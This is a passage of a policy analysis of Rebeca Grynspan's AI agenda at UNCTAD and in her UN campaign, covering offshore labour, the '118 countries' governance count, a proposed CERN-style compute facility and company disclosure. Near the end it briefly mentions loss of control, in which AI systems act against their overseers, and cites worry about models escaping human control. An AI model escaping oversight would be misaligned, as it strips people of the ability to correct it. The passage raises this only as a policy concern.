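Raymond and Dillon also looked at India, the companies' main offshore centre for engineering. They found no shift of hiring towards India, although AI might have made Indian teams more attractive by easing communication and helping them learn a company's systems. If anything, hiring slowed somewhat more sharply there than at home. This fits the service version of the worked example, in which the work shrinks without moving back. But the data end in June 2025, before the newer coding tools reached large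 companies, and they cover only the multinationals' own staff, not staff at Indian firms that sell software services.

Freelancers have less protection than employees. On one large platform, job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The figures cover the whole platform, so they don't show whether workers in poor countries lost more than others. But freelancers in countries like Bangladesh compete for foreign clients in a market with far more workers than jobs.

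AI has also created some low-wage exports. Developers pay people in poorer countries to label training data, and one hour of medical video can take about 800 hours to label. Poorer countries keep their labour-cost advantage in this work, but the jobs are often bad. UNCTAD reports pay of under $2 an hour and workdays of up to 10 hours in countries such as Kenya and Uganda, and some of the workers there and in India have science or engineering degrees. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) predicts that AI companies' market power will hold this pay down.

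Evidence of damage is currently much weaker for factories, the subject of the original claim, than for services, where Grynspan hoped that countries would find new jobs. FII Institute (2026) asserts that generative AI and advanced robotics "are closing this pathway" of growth through cheap-labour exports, but that describes what the technology might make possible, not how many factories have moved.

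### Steering AI towards helping workers

UNCTAD proposes steering AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them. Governments would fund research into such AI, buy it themselves and give tax incentives to companies that develop it. UNCTAD also suggests that countries that tax capital less than labour reconsider this, because it rewards companies for automating. It also recommends retraining for workers whose jobs AI takes over, further training for those whose jobs it changes, and a role for workers in designing the tools.

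Rich countries and China control most of the money and tax policy that could steer AI. As Korinek and colleagues point out, a country that develops a technology has no incentive to consider its effects on workers elsewhere. Poorer countries have more control over which tools they adopt and how they adapt them than over how AI is developed.

Augmentation alone also does not protect a low-wage exporter. In the worked example, the damage depends on how many hours of labour remain, so a tool that helps an American worker finish in 12 minutes does as much harm as a machine that replaces most of her work. Augmentation protects the exporter if it helps that country's workers in particular, for example by improving their English or making up for their lack of experience, or if lower prices bring in enough new orders.

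UNCTAD's staff are cautious about the evidence for such gains. They write that most studies of AI and productivity cover early adopters in rich countries, and that nobody yet knows whether latecomers will benefit as much. Many of the studies also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of good management, because better-run companies adopt AI first. They cite a paper in which Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that AI helped the best scientists most. In May 2025, a month after UNCTAD published its report, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had been a student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

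The ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work, on which Grynspan sat, made related proposals in 2019. It wanted humans to keep control over final decisions, workers and managers to negotiate how technology changes jobs, and governments to regulate the use of data and algorithms at work. It also called for an international system to make digital labour platforms and their clients respect minimum rights. This could help freelancers in Bangladesh and data workers in Kenya, though higher labour standards would raise the cost of hiring them.

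## Inclusive governance: who makes the rules and who gets computing power

In Grynspan's argument, "inclusive" means having both a voice in making the rules for AI and access to the technology, above all to computing power. In her October 2025 speech, she called for developing countries to have a "voice in setting standards and norms" and proposed a shared facility to give them access to AI infrastructure.

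A country can have a say in the rules for AI without having access to computing power, or the reverse. Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, even if it has no AI chips, and a company in Nairobi can rent computing power from an American cloud provider even if Kenya's government has no say in the rules.

### Counting the 118 countries

Grynspan told the ministers that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, were "absent from major global AI governance discussions". The figure comes from the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a group of experts who served in a personal capacity. They took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each country had joined. UNCTAD lists the seven in its 2025 report:

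- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a code of conduct for advanced AI (2023)
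- the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity (2024)

The G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) had joined all seven, while the 118 countries that had joined none made up about 61% of the UN's membership.

Some of these absences follow from the choice of initiatives, because a country outside the G7 cannot decide on its own to join a G7 leaders' statement. The count also gives every country the same weight, regardless of population. China, India and Brazil are not among the 118 because they belong to the G20, and these three developing countries have more than a third of the world's people. Only the Council of Europe's convention is legally binding, so most of the 118 missed a set of voluntary principles.

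More seriously, the experts left out the UN itself. In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which UNCTAD calls the first global standard on the subject. The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, before the Global Digital Compact. The UN even wrote a white paper for the advisory body about the UN's existing work on AI rules. Grynspan's wording is therefore too strong. It would be accurate to say that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN.

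The count is still good evidence that rich countries led the early work on AI rules. UNCTAD's staff argue that this affects what the rules cover. Developing countries supply minerals for AI hardware and workers to moderate content, and rules written without these countries may overlook the damage from mining or the moderators' working conditions. AI companies also have less reason to cooperate with a government whose market is small.

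### The UN's panel and dialogue

The newest of the seven initiatives dates from 2024, and the UN has since set up both bodies the Compact promised. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva, where the UN's scientific panel presented its first report (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). The Dialogue is open to all UN member states, so the 118 countries now have a forum for AI governance. However, it cannot make binding rules, and the governments with the most influence over AI companies can still make their own arrangements outside it.

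Taking part also requires people who know the subject. UNCTAD observes that only large companies can afford to attend all the industry bodies working on AI governance, and small states have a similar problem with diplomatic meetings. UNCTAD said in its statement for *Digital Cooperation Day, 80th UN General Assembly* that two thirds of developed countries had a national AI strategy, but only six of the least developed countries did. A government that has not worked out what it wants from AI will find it hard to contribute to these discussions. This is probably why Grynspan asked countries in October for "concrete roadmaps" on infrastructure, data and skills.

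Kanni Wignaraja, UNDP's director for Asia and the Pacific, argued that the Pacific should have a voice in making the rules for AI. AI monitoring of fisheries has helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Wignaraja called such results real wins, but "wins within a system the Pacific did not design". She thought the region could still influence the rules if it acted before other countries agreed on them.

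### The CSTD and data governance

In the Global Digital Compact, member states also asked the CSTD, the UN commission for which UNCTAD is the secretariat, to set up a working group on data governance and to report on progress to the General Assembly in 2026. Data governance means the rules on who may collect, use, share and move data. The group's subjects include basic principles of data governance for development, ways to make national and regional data systems work together, the sharing of benefits from data, and safe data flows across borders.

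These questions matter for Grynspan's argument because a country with few chips may still have valuable data, such as health records or recordings of its languages. Rules on sharing the benefits could give it something to bargain with. She described the group as "very inclusive" because it includes companies and other outsiders as well as governments. Their participation adds expertise, but large technology companies have a direct interest in how freely data can move, which may make agreement harder to reach.

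The group seems to have produced little by mid-2026. In a May statement on the commission's latest annual session, the chair of the CSTD (2026) reported discussions of AI and the coming Global Dialogue, but no agreed principles on data. The commission has chosen data governance as the main theme of its next session, in April 2027, so it will still be debating the subject after the reporting deadline.

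The opening statement to the 2026 session, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, sounds a lot like Grynspan, but UNCTAD issued it while she was on leave.

### A shared facility modelled on CERN

The most ambitious proposal on access is a shared facility modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded together because none could afford its machines alone. Grynspan told the ministers that building AI infrastructure in every country might not be possible, "but if we come together, we can share some infrastructure".

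She presented the facility mainly as a way to spread the technology. UNCTAD's staff are more ambitious and want it to support cutting-edge research and counterbalance the technology giants. They suggest several linked centres in different countries, with common security rules. This would suit many small projects, but training a very large model works best with the chips close together. The plan is also not entirely settled. Grynspan spoke of one global facility, but the official summary of the meeting, UNCTAD's *Harnessing artificial intelligence for inclusive and sustainable development* (2025), records her recommending "shared digital facilities".

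UNCTAD gives no budget for the AI facility. CERN's members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. Under the same formula, rich countries and China would provide most of the money for an AI facility, and the governments of the countries with the biggest AI companies would be paying for a counterweight to those companies.

An example with invented numbers shows why computing power is hard to share. Suppose the facility buys 10,000 AI chips for $300 million. If the 118 countries share them equally, each gets the use of about 85 chips. That is enough to adapt an open-weight model to a local language, but companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more. The facility could instead give time to the best research proposals, as scientific laboratories usually do. Each winning team would then get a useful amount, but many of these teams would come from universities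 in rich countries unless the facility reserved time for others.

Another difference from CERN is that AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas the tunnel for CERN's largest machine dates from the 1980s and is still in use. If the facility in the example replaced its chips every five years, it would need $60 million a year for chips, plus money for electricity, buildings and staff. With only a one-off donation, it would end up with an outdated machine.

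A facility open to researchers from every UN member would also need permission to buy advanced AI chips and let people use them. American companies design most of these chips, and the United States restricts their export to China and some other countries. The facility would therefore need the US government's cooperation, which is hard to count on now that the United States is leaving UNCTAD.

The facility does not appear to have won formal support from UNCTAD's members. Their conference adopted a political declaration and a longer outcome document, the Geneva Consensus, on 23 October 2025, two days after Grynspan's speech, according to the conference report by UNCTAD (2025). In her speech, she said only that the outcome document could recognise the importance of closing digital divides and helping developing countries use new technology. The summary of the outcome by UNCTAD (2025) does not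 mention a shared facility. UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* (2025), an article about the ministers' discussions, describes the facility as one "avenue" to wider access, not as a decision.

UNCTAD's report also suggests a cheaper option, in which developing countries would rent computing power jointly and negotiate a better price than any of them could get alone. They could start sooner and would not have to replace the chips themselves. But they would be renting from the companies whose dominance worries Grynspan, and Tech Policy Press warned about this dependence.

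Either plan would cover only a small part of the need. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told the October meeting that Africa had less than 1% of the world's data capacity and would need $2.6 trillion in investment by 2030 to close the infrastructure gap.

### Advice, open innovation and South–South cooperation

UNCTAD also proposes a global hub for AI skills. Its model is the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help and connects them with experts. A health ministry that wanted to use AI to read X-rays, for instance, could ask the hub for help choosing a system, testing it on local patients and training staff.

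This would cost much less than a shared facility, and it fits a complaint Grynspan made at her General Assembly hearing. She said that as Costa Rica's vice-president, she was often offered help she did not need and could not get the help she needed. A hub that responds to requests might avoid this problem. But the climate centre depends heavily on donors, and it belongs to a climate treaty that nearly every country has joined. AI has no equivalent treaty. The closest thing so far is a UN-supported network for building AI skills, to which more than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute.

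To support open innovation, UNCTAD proposes connecting the world's collections of open data, software and AI models, with common standards and trusted hubs to check quality and security. Small teams would then not have to search dozens of sites and guess which models are safe to use. UN members already committed in the Compact to developing open models and data. However, connecting collections cannot make companies publish what they prefer to keep secret. UNCTAD notes that private companies run most of the new open data platforms for AI, and that company researchers contributed only 3.8% of academic papers on AI in 2023.

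South–South cooperation means developing countries helping each other. UNCTAD suggests regional research centres, joint projects on shared problems such as crop disease, and AI provisions in trade agreements. One programme has already set up four research networks across Africa, and the BRICS countries have an AI study group. Neighbours with similar crops or languages may well have more use for each other's data than for a model from California. For advanced technology, however, the obvious partner is China, and a country that switches from American to Chinese models and chips does not necessarily gain more control.

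### Making companies disclose more

UNCTAD's proposal on disclosure would help governments and the public judge the AI systems they use, though it would not give anyone computing power. The proposal is based on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, in which companies publish information about matters such as pollution and working conditions.

AI companies would assess how their systems affect jobs, the environment, human rights and safety, before and after release. They would also publish explanations of how the systems work and what data they use, which auditors would check. UNCTAD would start with voluntary certification and make reporting compulsory once good standards exist. Regulators could then fine companies that broke the rules, or limit the use of their systems.

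Many stock exchanges already require companies to publish ESG reports or explain why they have not. An exchange can only require this of companies listed on it, so governments would have to cover the rest. If a small country demanded reports, a company might leave its market instead. The rules would work best if the United States, the European Union and China adopted them. UNCTAD warns that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could increase the concentration that Grynspan wants to reduce.

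### AI in Grynspan's campaign

As a candidate for Secretary-General, Grynspan has said less about this than she did at UNCTAD. In *A New Vision for the United Nations*, Grynspan (2026) writes that AI is "moving faster than any technology in history" and is changing economies, armed forces and work. She wants the UN to work with the people developing AI and to speed up its spread so that digital divides do not grow. She also wants the UN to use AI itself, for example to spot conflicts early. She does not mention the shared facility, company disclosure or the 118 countries.

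In the transcript of Grynspan's three-hour hearing in the General Assembly on 22 April 2026, the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Rebeca Grynspan Mayufis* (2026), AI comes up only in her opening statement, where she said that an algorithm "created in one country reshapes lives in every other". None of the governments or civil society groups asked her about it. They asked about wars, debt, climate change and the UN's finances.

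At a debate between the candidates on 23 July, the moderators asked what the Secretary-General should do about powerful private companies, according to the United Nations' transcript, *UN Town Hall*. Grynspan recommended "polylateralism", by which she meant bringing companies, scientists and civil society together with governments. She praised the UN's new scientific work on AI and said civil society had to be involved because AI raised questions of human rights and regulation. She did not say what the regulations should be.

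Her rivals differed more on the rules. Michelle Bachelet of Chile wanted clear rules for governments and companies, along with support for innovation. Grossi thought top-down regulation would not work because companies develop AI in many countries at once. He said inspecting autonomous weapons the way his agency inspects nuclear material "would be an illusion", and preferred to agree on some standards of behaviour with the developers. Grynspan's answer was compatible with either approach.

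In 1 for 8 Billion's *Policy Profile*, an assessment of her platform by NGOs, two development organisations write that she has not addressed how AI and other new technologies "may shape development outcomes", although she made closing the digital divide one of three priorities for AI governance. That is a fair criticism of her campaign, but it does not fit her UNCTAD speeches, where she gave development as her main reason for caring about AI.

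### Distribution and safety

Grynspan has talked much less about the misuse of AI than about who benefits from it. In a 2024 speech, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, twenty-seventh session (Opening plenary)*, she mentioned cybercrime, disinformation, political interference and "a great unknown". She then said the "biggest risk of all" was leaving billions of people in the developing world behind. In her 2026 vision, she adds cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, and autonomous systems, which she lists among new threats to international security. To address the cyberattacks, she wants the UN to provide a space for dialogue.

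Neither these speeches nor Grynspan's vision addresses loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop it. UNCTAD's staff touch on it near the end of their 2025 report, writing that AI "could evolve into an active agent" and that the room for error may shrink. They also suggest that governments could require companies to hold licences at every stage from buying hardware to releasing a model. That would be a strong safety measure, but Grynspan has not argued for it herself.

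There are good reasons for her emphasis. UNCTAD's job is trade and development, and other bodies were already working on safety. Exclusion is also happening now. Grynspan pointed out in 2024 that only 37% of people in low-income countries had used the internet in 2023. Safety rules also need wide support to work, because criminals can operate from countries that had no part in writing the rules and have little reason to enforce them.

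But harm from AI would spread beyond the countries that build it. A hospital in a poor country may have weaker defences against a cyberattack than one in California, and less money to recover, so safety is also a development issue. Other leaders with economic or global mandates have connected the two more directly than Grynspan. In Infobae's *El mundo no puede permitirse fallar con la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF mentions the worry that powerful models might escape human control, and warns that such risks could combine to threaten financial stability. In July, Guterres named safety guardrails as one of three priorities for AI governance, alongside helping developing countries and protecting the environment.

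The two aims can also conflict. The faster AI spreads, the less time there is to test it. People with bad intentions could also use a shared facility or an open collection of models unless someone checked the users. Those checks would make access less equal, particularly if a few powerful governments decided who passed. UNCTAD mentions security rules for both proposals but does not explain who would apply them.

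In other respects they support each other. Researchers outside the big companies often lack the computing power to test large models, and a public facility could give it to them. Company disclosure would give those researchers, and the governments of countries that only import AI, more information about a system's dangers.
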